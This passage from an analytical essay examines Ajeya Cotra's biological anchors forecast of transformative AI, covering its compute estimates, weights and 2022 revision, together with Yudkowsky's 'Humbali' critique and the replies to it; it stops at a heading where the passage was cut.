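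The second adjustment accounted for the fact that nobody had yet built such a system. Cotra thought that if about as much computation as AlphaStar used were enough, some company would already have spent the money and collected the profits. She therefore ruled out everything below 10²³ FLOP. She reduced the probability between 10²³ and 10²⁷ FLOP, by less at higher figures, and left it unchanged above 10²⁷. This removed about 30% of the lifetime estimate's probability and raised its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP. It removed about 10% from one other estimate and very little from the rest.

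So the median is about 10,000 times the biological quantity. A factor of 1,000 came from a judgement about how machines compare with nature, and the rest came from the state of the AI industry. Cotra still thought the anchor unlikely to be right and gave it a weight of 5%. It would hold only if a model far smaller than the brain were enough, or if researchers found a way to train large models on much less data than the trend implied.

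### The evolution anchor

For evolution Cotra multiplied three rough numbers. Nervous systems appeared around 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds. The typical animal over that period was tiny, and she used the nematode, a small worm, to represent it. The species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, so she allowed 10⁴ FLOP/s per worm. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive at once run from 10²⁰ to 10²², and she took 10²¹ as the average population:

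10⁴ FLOP/s × 10²¹ animals × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Nematodes account for much of the computation in the estimate based on evolution. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the nematodes' 10²⁵. The human population also reached the billions only very recently, whereas tiny animals have probably been about as numerous throughout the evolutionary period being counted.

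These inputs are rough. Six hundred million years is closer to 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which would double the total, and the nematode population could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. Still, Ahuja and Schmidt reached a fairly close independent estimate in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors*, using energy instead of neuron counts to get upper bounds of 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰.

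Cotra left the median of the evolution anchor at 10⁴¹, although she had raised the lifetime anchor. She saw a case for lowering it, because she thought engineers could improve on evolution quite easily, for instance with smaller populations and clearer tests of intelligence. She kept it at 10⁴¹ partly to make up for things she had not counted, such as the computation it might take to simulate the DNA of very simple ancestors, and partly because she had spent the least time on this estimate. To allow for improvements on evolution, she gave the estimate a long tail towards smaller amounts of compute. She gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

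### Brain-sized networks and the effective horizon

The estimates that Cotra relied on most come from a formula for training a neural network roughly as powerful as the brain:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. A language model processes three or four words in that time. Cotra's central estimate for F was 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than a brain.

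P is the number of parameters. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. Cotra thought the model would have to run between 0.1 and 10 times a second to keep up with human speech, reading and reactions. Together, these ranges give 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, which gives 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than her estimate of the number of synapses in the brain.

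A model with P parameters needs K × P^α data points, or separate pieces of experience. Cotra fitted this term to results from existing AI models, whose data needs grow slightly more slowly than their size. In one of her worked examples, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8, so a brain-sized network needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points, or roughly two per parameter.

The remaining variable is H, the effective horizon length, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. When a language model predicts the next word, the answer arrives immediately, so the horizon is about a second. For a model that handles customer service calls, feedback might not come until the end of the call, a few minutes later, although Cotra expected most of its training to go on learning to write sensible English, which has a much shorter horizon. Finding out which of two models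 is better at running a research programme might take years. Each data point has to last as long as the horizon, so a thousandfold increase in H multiplies the training compute by a thousand.

Cotra considered anything from one second to several years plausible, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She divided the range into three bands, each covering a factor of 1,000, and made a separate estimate for each:

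- Short horizon: from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. The median training compute is 10³¹ FLOP.
- Medium horizon: from 17 minutes to about 12 days, with a median of nearly nine hours. The median training compute is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.
- Long horizon: from about 12 days to 32 years, with a median of one year. The median training compute is 10³⁸ FLOP.

The medium estimate is easy to check by hand. Nine hours is about 3.2 × 10⁴ seconds, so

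10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

This is about seven times Cotra's median. She ran whole probability distributions through the formula, so a calculation with single values may not match exactly. But the bands differ only in H, so their medians should be exactly 1,000 times apart, and hers are about 3,000 times apart. These medians are best treated as accurate to within a factor of about ten.

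### Is a long horizon necessary?

Cotra's case for a long horizon starts from the claim that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person, because it would either take over a wide range of jobs or do research in fields where there was nothing to copy. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is far less efficient than that, and it had not improved dramatically in decades of use. So developers would probably need meta-learning, using SGD to find a model that has its own, better way of learning. Evolution seems to have done something similar by selecting animals over many generations, each typically lasting months or years. If it takes a generation to find out which of two animals learns better, it might take about as long to find out which of two models does.

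Cotra used the same reasoning to explain why meta-learning had achieved so little by 2020. She considered a model that could master an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person, and assumed a one-hour horizon and a network between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size, with 3 × 10⁹ parameters running at 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. Nobody had spent that much on teaching a computer to learn video games, so the lack of such a model was not evidence that the method would fail.

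Long tasks may not require long training horizons, however. People can judge right away whether a step is sensible, just as adults praise a child for brushing her teeth years before she sees the benefit. Developers might separately train the short steps that make up a long chain of reasoning. Skills learned on small problems may carry over to large ones. Some work also comes in short episodes, such as a venture capitalist's decision on whether to invest in a company. A game of Dota lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program won with a horizon of around two minutes because it was so good at fast combat that mediocre strategy was enough.

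Most real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon can be very sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's models, a fraction q of the training data goes to one-second skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to ten-second skills, and so on up to 32 years. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, nearly all of which comes from the roughly 13% of the data left for the longest skills. Nobody knew the right value of q, or whether the mixture followed this pattern. Cotra began her research thinking that long-horizon skills would account for most of the training compute and ended it very unsure. Her conversations led her to think that differing intuitions about this explained much of the disagreement over timelines.

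She also expected the shortcuts to work better in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020, once researchers had developed the tools and know-how for them. She noted that a more accurate model would make short horizons more probable over time, but she left this out of hers.

### The genome anchor

The human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far less than the brain that grows from it, and evolution searched only over genomes. Cotra therefore considered a model that runs at the same 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second but has only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, one for each byte. Because this approach copies what evolution did, she assumed a long horizon of one to 32 years. Her median estimate is 3 × 10³³ FLOP, less than the medium-horizon estimate, because a model with so few parameters needs far fewer data points.

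Taken literally, this would require researchers to design something like a genome, a compact code that unfolds into a powerful network. Cotra was sceptical because each parameter would be used in millions of operations each time the network ran, compared with 1 to 100 in ordinary networks. If that were easy, she reasoned, researchers would already have done it to save money. She preferred a looser interpretation, in which the network has the usual number of parameters but only a genome's worth of its training needs the long horizon.

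The video game example counts against both versions. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's. If the compute needed for learning to learn depended on genome size, a model that could master new games would have cost less than $3 million to train, but several groups had tried to train one without success. Cotra gave the anchor a weight of 10%.

### Weighting the estimates

Cotra treated the long-horizon estimate as a cautious default. It assumes a network ten times as powerful as the brain, years of experience per data point and no shortcuts. She thought there was an 80% chance that this much computation or less would be enough with 2020 algorithms, and a 90% chance that the evolution estimate or less would be. She then divided the 90% among the six anchors, giving the most to the medium horizon because she thought some combination of shortcuts would probably shorten a horizon of months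 to hours or days.

Secondary accounts do not all report the same figures. Epoch AI, for example, reverses the weights of the short and long horizons and puts their medians closer together. The table lists the anchors from least to most compute.

| Anchor | Cotra's median FLOP | Cotra's weight | Epoch AI's median FLOP | Epoch AI's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 10²⁸ | 5% |
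| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none | 10% | none | 10% |

The difference is small, since the three horizons together get 65% in both versions. But short horizons are more likely than long ones in Cotra's own text, and the summary reverses that order.

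Cotra reserved the last 10% for the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Perhaps SGD could never find a transformative model however long it ran, or perhaps the brain is much more powerful than she thought. She considered 25% defensible but could not see how anyone would justify 50%. Her main evidence against a figure that high was that AI had already matched some animal abilities with a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used. AlphaStar's training used less computation than her estimate for a single second of evolution, so if researchers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been only about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals. She also thought that most experts who doubted machine learning had not considered training runs of 10⁴¹ FLOP, some 18 orders of magnitude beyond AlphaStar. She thought they had little basis for confidence that such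 a run would fail.

Forecasters must choose the weights by personal judgement because no calculation can settle them, and Cotra says that they depend on intuitions that vary from person to person. The choice affects the result a good deal because the medians in the table span 13 orders of magnitude.

### When someone could afford it

Cotra then estimated how much computation the largest training run could use in each year up to 2100. Epoch AI describes the three trends she combined:

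- Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. In 2019 the best image classifier needed 44 times less training compute to match a celebrated program from 2012, which means the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower pace, a halving every two to three years, partly because a transformative model might need progress on several separate problems at once. She also limited the total gain, with a different limit for each anchor.
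- The price of computation halves every 2.5 years or so, until it has fallen by a factor of a million.
- Spending on the largest training run rises quickly until 2025 and then doubles every two years. It stops at 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy, a ceiling Cotra took from projects such as the Manhattan Project.

A simplified calculation for the medium-horizon estimate shows how these combine. At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a price that Cotra considered optimistic for 2020, 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP would have cost $3 × 10¹⁷, several thousand times the world's annual output. To reach one per cent of American GDP, then about $210 billion, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1.4 million, or a little over 20 halvings. If algorithms and prices each halve the cost every 2.5 years, it halves 0.8 times a year, and the model becomes affordable after about 26 years, in 2046. This ignores economic growth,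 which would bring the date forward, and the limit on algorithmic gains, which could delay it.

By the same arithmetic, once spending has reached its ceiling, a horizon 1,000 times as long delays the forecast date by about 12 years. The full range of uncertainty about the horizon, from one second to 32 years, shifts the date by about 37 years.

Cotra combined the whole distribution with these trends and estimated a probability of about 8% that the computation would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Of the remaining 22% probability in 2100, 10 percentage points come from the possibility that all six anchors are too low, in which case she assumed transformative AI would not arrive this century. The other 12 points cover cases in which one of the anchors is right but nobody can afford the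 computation by 2100.

These are probabilities that the necessary computing power will be affordable, which Cotra used as a proxy for the arrival of transformative AI, as she explained in *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), an interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP. She expected the model's probabilities to be too high in the early years, because regulation or some other obstacle might hold developers back even when they had the computing power. She thought they would be too low for later decades, because by then researchers would probably have found a route other than scaling up the methods of 2020.

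### The weakest inputs and the 2022 revision

Cotra worried most about the effective horizon, but she seems to have put the least work into algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* quotes her as saying she had done "very little research" on it, and the rate she assumed was much too slow. She also projected the trend for up to 80 years, and even a well-studied trend might not have lasted that long.

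Cotra gave the compute required a very wide probability distribution but entered the trends in affordability as single numbers, so her final probabilities did not reflect her uncertainty about those trends. Barnett criticized this in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*. He also thought that hardware prices would fall more slowly than she assumed. When he corrected for both, the forecast became more uncertain and its dates moved later.

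Cotra, by contrast, brought her median forward to 2040 in August 2022, as Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, report. She explained the change in her post *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*. She now had a more specific and somewhat lower bar in mind, AI that could automate AI research. Much of that work is programming, where feedback comes quickly, so she thought short horizons more likely than before and suspected that human-like meta-learning might be unnecessary. She also expected early commercial successes to attract more money and speed up research before transformative AI arrived. Larger models had also kept improving, in some cases faster than she had expected.

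She also corrected her estimate of how much computation a dollar could buy, which had been too low, raising her figure for 2025 from 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to 3.8 × 10¹⁸. In the simplified calculation above, this correction alone brings the date forward by about four years. However, the 2040 median was her overall personal judgement, not the output of a new run of the model.

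## Is the brain's compute a base rate? The argument and the replies

After Cotra published a median of about 2050, people with their own AI timelines had to decide whether to move towards hers. Yudkowsky recalls meeting someone who was puzzled, and even offended, that he had not done so. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he gives this attitude to a character called Humbali, who keeps interrupting the other speakers to defend humility and the outside view. Humbali claims that the brain's compute is a base rate, so a forecaster who is unsure of her own ideas should centre her forecast on it.

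Yudkowsky invented Humbali to lose the argument, and he makes clear that Open Philanthropy, where Cotra worked, did not argue this way. Humbali's argument is still worth considering, because his advice sounds a lot like Tetlock's and a reader who has just learned to look for base rates could easily reach the same conclusion.

### Humbali's argument

When Yudkowsky dismisses Moravec's forecast, Humbali protests that Moravec has at least found a reference class, which is what superforecasters look for. AGI would be very unlikely to exist yet if the fastest supercomputers could do only 10⁷ operations a second, and its absence would be surprising if they could do 10¹⁹. Moravec's figure for the brain, 10¹³, is halfway between these in orders of magnitude. Humbali concludes that people who doubt their own theory of AGI should spread their probability over a wide range of dates, centered on the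 date when computers match the brain.

His argument needs four premises:

1. A forecaster who is unsure of her own reasoning should start from a base rate, and the less sure she is, the closer she should stay to it.
2. The brain's compute is a base rate for the compute AGI will need.
3. Nobody has a better one.
4. The figure is as likely to be too high as too low, so further doubts should widen her forecast without moving its centre.

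Yudkowsky mostly does not dispute the first premise. He even follows a version of it, pushing his own dates a little later because events have tended to run slower than he guessed. Summers made the same kind of correction to his employees' estimates. The dispute is about the other three premises, mainly the second.

### One brain and no frequency

A base rate is how often something has happened, whereas the brain's 10¹³ or 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is an amount. An amount can still be a good guide for a forecast, as the curriculum expert's "seven to ten years" would have been for Kahneman's team. But that figure was based on how long other teams had taken to do the same job. There is no similar record of how much computation AGI projects have needed, because none has succeeded yet.

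The brain also does badly on the four conditions for a fair base rate. The first is that the rate must come from several cases. The billions of human brains share one design and one evolutionary history, so measuring more of them would only improve the estimate for a single case.

Other animals might supply more cases, including the failures that the second condition requires. Elephants and whales have large brains but did not develop science or industry, which perhaps shows that a brain can do a great deal of computing without reaching human-level intelligence. These cases are hard to interpret, however, because animals may differ in how much they gain from intelligence. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the researcher Carl Shulman cites claims that the correlation between IQ and success at work is 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but nearer 0.2 for simple manual labour. He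 presumes it is much lower for animals that graze or have no hands. If so, an elephant might have gained little from being cleverer, and its failure to become cleverer would be weak evidence of how much computation intelligence takes.

The fourth condition is that the forecaster chooses the reference class before seeing the forecast it gives, and Humbali breaks it repeatedly. In a scene set in about 2006, another character argues that the right quantity is all the computation evolution used to produce the brain, and puts it at 10⁴³ operations. Humbali decides he had picked the wrong quantity and adopts the new figure. Later he treats Open Philanthropy's forecast of 2050 as the base rate. When Yudkowsky asks why he should defer to those particular people, Humbali replies that the natural reference class is the people he spends time with.

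This is a caricature, but there are many biological quantities to choose from. Cotra's six medians range from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. She avoided Humbali's mistake by publishing all six with their weights, though she chose the weights by her own judgement.

That leaves the third condition, that past cases resemble the new one in whatever drives the outcome. The brain's compute isn't a base rate in the ordinary sense, but it could still be a good anchor, a sensible number to start from, if brains and AGI are alike in this way. Yudkowsky has several separate reasons for thinking they aren't.

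### The compute required depends on what people know

Yudkowsky's main objection, which he also made to Moravec, is that the compute needed for AGI falls as people learn how to build it, and nobody has a graph of that knowledge. He compares Moravec to a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because he can see better there. Moravec could estimate the retina's computation and extend the trend in hardware, but he needed to know how much compute AGI would take given what people knew about building it.

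Yudkowsky illustrates why one missing number matters so much with a joke, "Moore's Law of Mad Science," in which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. Even if this were true, you couldn't tell when the danger would arrive unless you knew today's minimum. If you guessed that it is 200 and that the cleverest people alive have an IQ of 190, you would calculate that the world has 15 years left, but you would have made up the 200. Yudkowsky adds that making five such guesses and putting wide error bars on each would not help.

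AI's history gives him some support. When Moravec wrote in 1988, people programmed a computer to play chess and then ran the program, with little or no separate training. In 2007 the winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar machine learning contest, combined 107 models because its designers had no standard way to improve a single model by using far more computation. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks with many layers, later provided one. It also made training the main use of computation, which Moravec had no good reason to expect.

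Karnofsky replied that Cotra estimated when one expensive way to build transformative AI would become affordable. She did not assume, as Yudkowsky supposes, that developers would use the methods of 2020. Somebody might find a cheaper way first, so on this reading her estimate is a soft upper bound, and such a discovery would not count against it.

This is a fair answer to the charge that Cotra overlooked new methods, but an argument for a bound doesn't justify a central estimate. As Astral Codex Ten notes, she saw reasons to treat her dates as an upper bound and other reasons to treat them as a lower bound, and chose a central estimate as a compromise. That compromise depends on the two kinds of error roughly cancelling out, which is Humbali's fourth premise.

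Cotra also accounted for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years. Yudkowsky tests this assumption against the past. He reckons that at this rate, algorithms would have become about 50 times more efficient between 2006 and 2021, so researchers could have reproduced any AI result of 2021 with the methods of 2006 and 50 times the computation. He finds this unbelievable, since in 2006 nobody knew how to train many-layered networks well.

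Whether hardware or software contributed more to progress in computer chess depends on the level of play used for the comparison. Christiano compared Fritz, which won the world computer championship in 1995, with a much later program, Stockfish 8. With the newer algorithms, a team could have won in 1995 using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing budget. Newer hardware would have cut the cost far more, by well over a thousandfold, so by this measure hardware contributed much more than software. But software contributed more to reaching the 2015 level of play, because the old algorithms could hardly reach that level on any computer.

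So the gain from better algorithms depends on whether you measure it at an old level of performance or a new one. The trend in image classifiers that Cotra started from measures how much less computation new methods need to match an old result. Her forecast depends instead on how much computation the methods of 2020 would need to reach a result that nobody has yet achieved. That amount could be far larger than the trend suggests, and it may be that no amount would be enough. Cotra partly allowed for this with her 10% chance that all six anchors are too low, but the smooth halving every few years makes it hard to see how large the problem could be.

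### Whether compute brings the knowledge with it

Shulman, who has links to both Open Philanthropy and Yudkowsky's institute, makes a more direct reply in the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He thinks AI progress comes from computation, researchers' work and time. In his view, forecasters should use all three but focus most on computation, because it has grown by many orders of magnitude while human labour in AI has grown by only a few. He also thinks that, in the available studies, hardware accounts for more of the progress.

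If Shulman is right, knowledge is less separate from computing power than Yudkowsky suggests. Researchers with bigger computers can run more experiments, and they look for methods that use the extra power well. Nobody can plot the growth of knowledge, but some of it would then follow the growth of computing power, which anyone can plot.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, objected that slow growth in the number of researchers doesn't mean that algorithms improve slowly, because even a constant number of researchers can keep producing new algorithms every year. She also asked whether Shulman really believed that old methods could match new ones with a reasonable amount of extra computation, and whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot that followed simple scripts, could compete with GPT-3 on a big enough computer.

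In Mark Xu's model, every algorithm has a range within which more computation improves it, and beyond that range the returns fall steeply. New algorithms perform about as well as old ones within the old ones' range. They also use computation more efficiently, but one of their main benefits is that they keep improving over a much wider range. Xu therefore credits most of the resulting progress to hardware, even though the new algorithm made it possible to use that hardware. As an example, he cites a comparison of two language model designs, the older LSTM and the transformer used in GPT-3.

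This fits the chess result quite well and accounts for Eliza. It less clearly settles whether hardware or algorithms deserve the credit. If a program cannot use a supercomputer until someone invents a new algorithm, both are necessary, and calling the gain "hardware progress" is partly a matter of convention. Forecasters mainly need to know whether the next algorithm will arrive in time. Xu's model depends on new algorithms arriving quickly enough that the supply of computation determines the rate of progress.

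Kosoy found that plausible enough to consider, but she saw no reason to accept another of the model's assumptions, that the relation between computation and performance stays smooth as very different algorithms replace one another. Charlie Steiner, another commenter, objected that software might change the amount of hardware needed for AGI by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and much less predictably than hardware improves.

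Kosoy's last doubt is the most damaging to a central estimate. Even if Xu is right about everything, the methods of 2020 might reach their limits long before anyone trains a network as large as the brain, and their successors might need a completely different amount of computation. Cotra's three horizon estimates, which have 65% of the weight in her model, are estimates of the computation needed to train a brain-sized network with roughly the methods of 2020. Kosoy could not see how Shulman's or Xu's arguments defended those estimates against this doubt.

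Xu largely conceded this. He defended the downward trend in the computation required but granted that the starting estimate might be wrong. Kokotajlo, who also took part, thought that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020. He didn't think people should put much weight on the brain-sized estimates either, or that Cotra's framework depended on them. A forecaster can keep Cotra's curves for price, spending and algorithms and estimate the computation required from other evidence. This is a reasonable defence of the framework, but it gives up Humbali's claim, since the estimate is no longer centred on the brain.

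Yudkowsky suspected that the abilities of a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would level off not far beyond GPT-3's. Later models went well past GPT-3, but developers changed much more than their size, so those models are not a clean test of his guess.

### Evolution did not work like an engineer

Yudkowsky thinks that building an AGI is too unlike evolution for either to serve as a base rate for the other. His requirement that the two be "sufficiently similar" restates the third condition.

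Part of his case is that some tasks must take the brain many more operations than they would take a well-programmed chip. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, and neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that anything the brain does at the speed of perception takes no more than 100 steps in sequence. The brain makes up for this by doing an enormous number of operations at once. A fast computer can imitate 1,000 simultaneous operations by doing them one after another, but a slow machine with many parts cannot always do the reverse, because a later step may need the result of an earlier one.

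The other part is about how brains came to exist. Evolution worked by mutation and selection, without foresight, whereas engineers can reason about a design, copy what works and reject a bad idea before building it. Yudkowsky thinks the two processes use computation so differently that the total for one has no bearing on the total for the other.

Yudkowsky has his fictional Moravec answer that evolution's stupidity is why the comparison is useful. If a blind process managed with 10¹³ operations a second, competent engineers should not need vastly more. Yudkowsky replies that, by the same theory, supercomputers should have matched the vision and agility of spiders, and they did not. This is a good challenge but not a decisive one, because the real Moravec could point out that robotics researchers had little access to supercomputers.

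Karnofsky likewise thinks people can use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. If so, the evolution figure may work as an upper bound, even though evolution is nothing like an engineering project. But the figure may not be a good median, and Karnofsky accepted that someone might reasonably object to using it that way.

How much the dissimilarity matters also depends on which of Cotra's anchors is used. She took the entire evolution estimate from natural history, so the objection applies to all of it. For the horizon estimates, she took the amount of training data from existing AI models, which are at least the same kind of thing as the system she was forecasting. The objection still applies to those estimates' brain-sized network, which Yudkowsky says he does not believe in.

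### The 20-watt comparison

The brain runs on about 20 watts. Nobody would infer that AGI will also need 20 watts, or that it will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with that much power, which they have been able to do since the first computers. Yudkowsky thinks Moravec's reasoning has the same form. If the brain's use of one resource could justify a forecast, its use of another should too, but the forecast based on power is absurd.

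He expects people to reply that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He answers that they will also use computation in very different ways, and that we notice the difference for energy only because we know how both use it. We know that people digest food to power their neurons, and that transistors switch an electric current.

Astral Codex Ten has a similar example about a Victorian scientist who wants to predict when people will build ships that travel through space. The Moon travels through space, so he decides that a ship will too once it is as big as the Moon. Ships were about 200 metres long in 1858, and he expects their length to double every 18 years. Using a figure for the Moon's diameter that is about a tenth of the true one, he arrives at 2052, the same as Cotra's median. The post says openly that the numbers were fudged to get this date. The scientist has a real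 trend and a natural object to compare it with, and his only mistake is to think that a ship can travel through space if it is big enough.

So a defender of biological anchors has to show that compute is different from length or power. Karnofsky, whom the same review quotes, says a forecast based on watts would interest him only under several conditions. There would have to be a sensible measure of the power used for useful computing, excluding waste, and AI performance would have to improve systematically as that power increased. AI's power consumption would have to be coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's just as AI began to succeed at tasks like vision and speech. AI should also have reached roughly insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption. Finally, there should be no better measure, but he thinks compute is one, since the main reason to expect more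 power to help is that it allows more computation.

That last point gives compute a causal link to capability that power lacks. If two computers finish running the same program, they give the same answer, even if one draws twice as much power. Extra power helps only when it is used for extra operations, which often do improve results. A chess program plays better when it can examine more positions, and in the years before Cotra's report, language models improved as developers trained larger ones on more data. Making the Victorian's ships longer, by contrast, did not bring them closer to reaching space.

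The watts comparison therefore fails to prove that compute is irrelevant, but it is a better argument against treating the brain's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the threshold for human-level ability. The scaling results show that performance rises with computation, at least within the range of a given method, but they give no reason to expect human-level ability at that figure in particular. They also show diminishing returns. Steiner pointed out that a fixed chess algorithm's rating rises only slowly as its computing power grows exponentially. If ordinary tasks are similar, a huge increase in computation may produce only a modest increase in ability.

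Applying the estimate of the brain's compute to AI requires evidence that AI systems and animals with similar compute have similar abilities. Karnofsky's condition about insects addresses this, and it is the hardest of his conditions to check. Cotra thought DeepMind's StarCraft program, which runs on about as much computation as a honeybee's brain, was about as impressive as a honeybee. Astral Codex Ten asks, "Impressive at what?" Bees can't play StarCraft and the program can't find flowers, so it is hard to say what would count as a match.

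Xu again conceded part of the point. He thought an estimate of the computation AGI needs could go wrong the way an estimate in watts would have in 1950. His trend lines might all be right and still give the wrong date because they started from the wrong place.

### Two unknown quantities

Yudkowsky also objects that we don't know how the brain uses computation or how the first AGI will use it, so we can't substitute one for the other. In his words, "an unknown key does not open an unknown lock". He adds that if we learned the details of both, we would probably be struck by how different they are, as we are by how differently brains and computers use energy. He concludes that we should discount the comparison now.

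The objection is easier to assess with a formula. Let B be the computation the brain performs and R the computation AGI requires, and let g be the number of orders of magnitude between them:

log₁₀ R = log₁₀ B + g

Carlsmith's work narrows the range for B, but that helps us estimate R only if we also know something about g. When B is a rate and R is a training total, g must also account for all the training.

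Cotra's numbers suggest that g is the larger source of uncertainty. Carlsmith's main range for the brain covers four orders of magnitude. The four anchors in the middle of Cotra's list, which carry 75% of the weight, have medians that span seven orders of magnitude, even though she used the same network speed in all four. If the two uncertainties are independent, they combine to roughly √(4² + 7²), or about eight orders of magnitude. Perfect knowledge of the brain's speed would reduce that to seven. This calculation is rough because it treats different kinds of range as comparable, but it suggests that better neuroscience would hardly narrow the forecast.

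However, both quantities depend partly on how hard the tasks are, so Yudkowsky goes too far if he means that they are unrelated. If recognising a face takes a lot of computation by any method, brains and machines both need a lot. Moravec's work on the retina relied on this. Karnofsky also thinks there is more reason to expect scientists to match the brain's use of computation, which depends on software, than its use of power, which depends on hardware.

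So B should give us some information about R. But the evidence for a close link comes mostly from vision, where engineers had programs to compare with the brain. No such programs existed for the parts of the brain we use to plan a career or do original research.

### Doubt does not point to a centre

Humbali's fourth premise allows him to treat every objection as a reason for wider error bars. He says that an unknown mistake in the 10⁴³ figure is as likely to make it too high as too low, so the median should stay where it is. Yudkowsky answers that some mistakes have a predictable direction. People seldom forget how to do things, so the known method that needs the least compute today will probably not be the one that needs the least in 30 years. The compute needed to rerun evolution was bound to be an overestimate of what AGI would require, because the method's main attraction was that you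 could use it without understanding anything about minds.

He suggests that anyone who insists on using biology should at least use two figures, with the computation evolution used as the high one and the computation of a single brain as the low one. As researchers learn more, the true requirement falls from the high figure towards the low one. He estimates that the invention of gradient descent had already lowered it by ten orders of magnitude. He regards both figures as bad anchors and offers the idea only as a way to slightly improve the answer from a mistaken method. Cotra had already done something like this, since most of her probability weight lies between the lifetime and evolution estimates and her algorithmic trend moves the whole range down over time.

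But the direction of the error is less obvious than Yudkowsky suggests. The fictional Open Philanthropy points out that his reasoning, applied in 1988, would have led him to tell Moravec to expect AGI before 2010. He partly concedes the point, saying that as a young man he hoped for an earlier date and owned a T-shirt that read "Singularity 2005". Astral Codex Ten raises the same objection, noting that earlier forecasters had mostly erred by expecting AI too soon, yet Yudkowsky was arguing that Cotra expected it too late.

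He then separates two claims that he had conflated: that the biological method tells us almost nothing about dates, and that Cotra's dates are too late, which comes from his own view of AI. The first doesn't support the second, because if the method is uninformative, we don't know the direction of its errors. That doesn't help Humbali, who needs errors in both directions to be equally likely. Not knowing the direction is no reason to think they are, and the imbalance could be large when the distribution covers a dozen orders of magnitude.

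Humbali's last argument draws on probability theory. A forecast that packs its probability into a few years has lower entropy, or is less spread out, than one that covers a century. Humbali reasons that Yudkowsky's forecast is more concentrated than Cotra's because Yudkowsky expects AGI earlier. He concludes that any doubt about the forecast should move Yudkowsky towards Cotra's.

Yudkowsky asks Humbali to consider a far more spread-out (higher-entropy) forecast, in which the median wait for AGI is another 50,000 years because our species has already existed for at least that long without building it. This forecast gives AGI only a 1 or 2% chance of arriving in the next thousand years, which Humbali has to agree is wildly overconfident. He ends up saying that a forecast with a median 30 years away is about as uncertain as is reasonable, which is the view he started with. Being uncertain is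 a reason to spread out your probability, but you need some other reason to choose where the median goes.

### Yudkowsky's own reference class

Yudkowsky is impatient with base rates, but he relies a good deal on one himself. His subtitle calls biological forecasting "The Trick That Never Works", and he supports this with a list of past attempts. He also cites the writer Charles Platt's generalization that forecasters always put strong AI 30 years in the future. By Yudkowsky's account, Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast each looked 22 years ahead, and Cotra's looked 32 years ahead.

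This reference class has its own problems. It is small, and Yudkowsky, who assembled it, was already sure of the answer. When he wrote in December 2021, it was too early to know whether Kurzweil's forecast of 2023 or Cotra's of 2052 would fail. The one clear failure by someone else is Moravec's forecast of 2010, and Moravec probably never gave that as a date for human-level AI. Yudkowsky also counts his own forecast from 1999, when he was a teenager and gave 2020 as the most realistic date. It failed, but he would not want anyone to judge the method by it.

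Platt's generalization has a somewhat better record. Astral Codex Ten reports that Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it didn't match 30 years well. The fit improved when he left out every prediction later than 2100, a choice he called arbitrary, and the median forecast was then 25 years ahead. The pattern is real enough to make a forecast of "about 30 years" slightly suspicious, because people may adjust their assumptions until the answer sounds reasonable. But it can't show that the forecast is wrong, since anyone who correctly expected AGI in 2050 would also have said "30 years" in 2020.

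One way to test whether forecasters are only repeating a comfortable number of years is to check whether their predicted date moves later by about a year every year. Cotra's personal median moved earlier, from about 2050 in 2020 to 2040 in 2022.

### What a forecaster can keep

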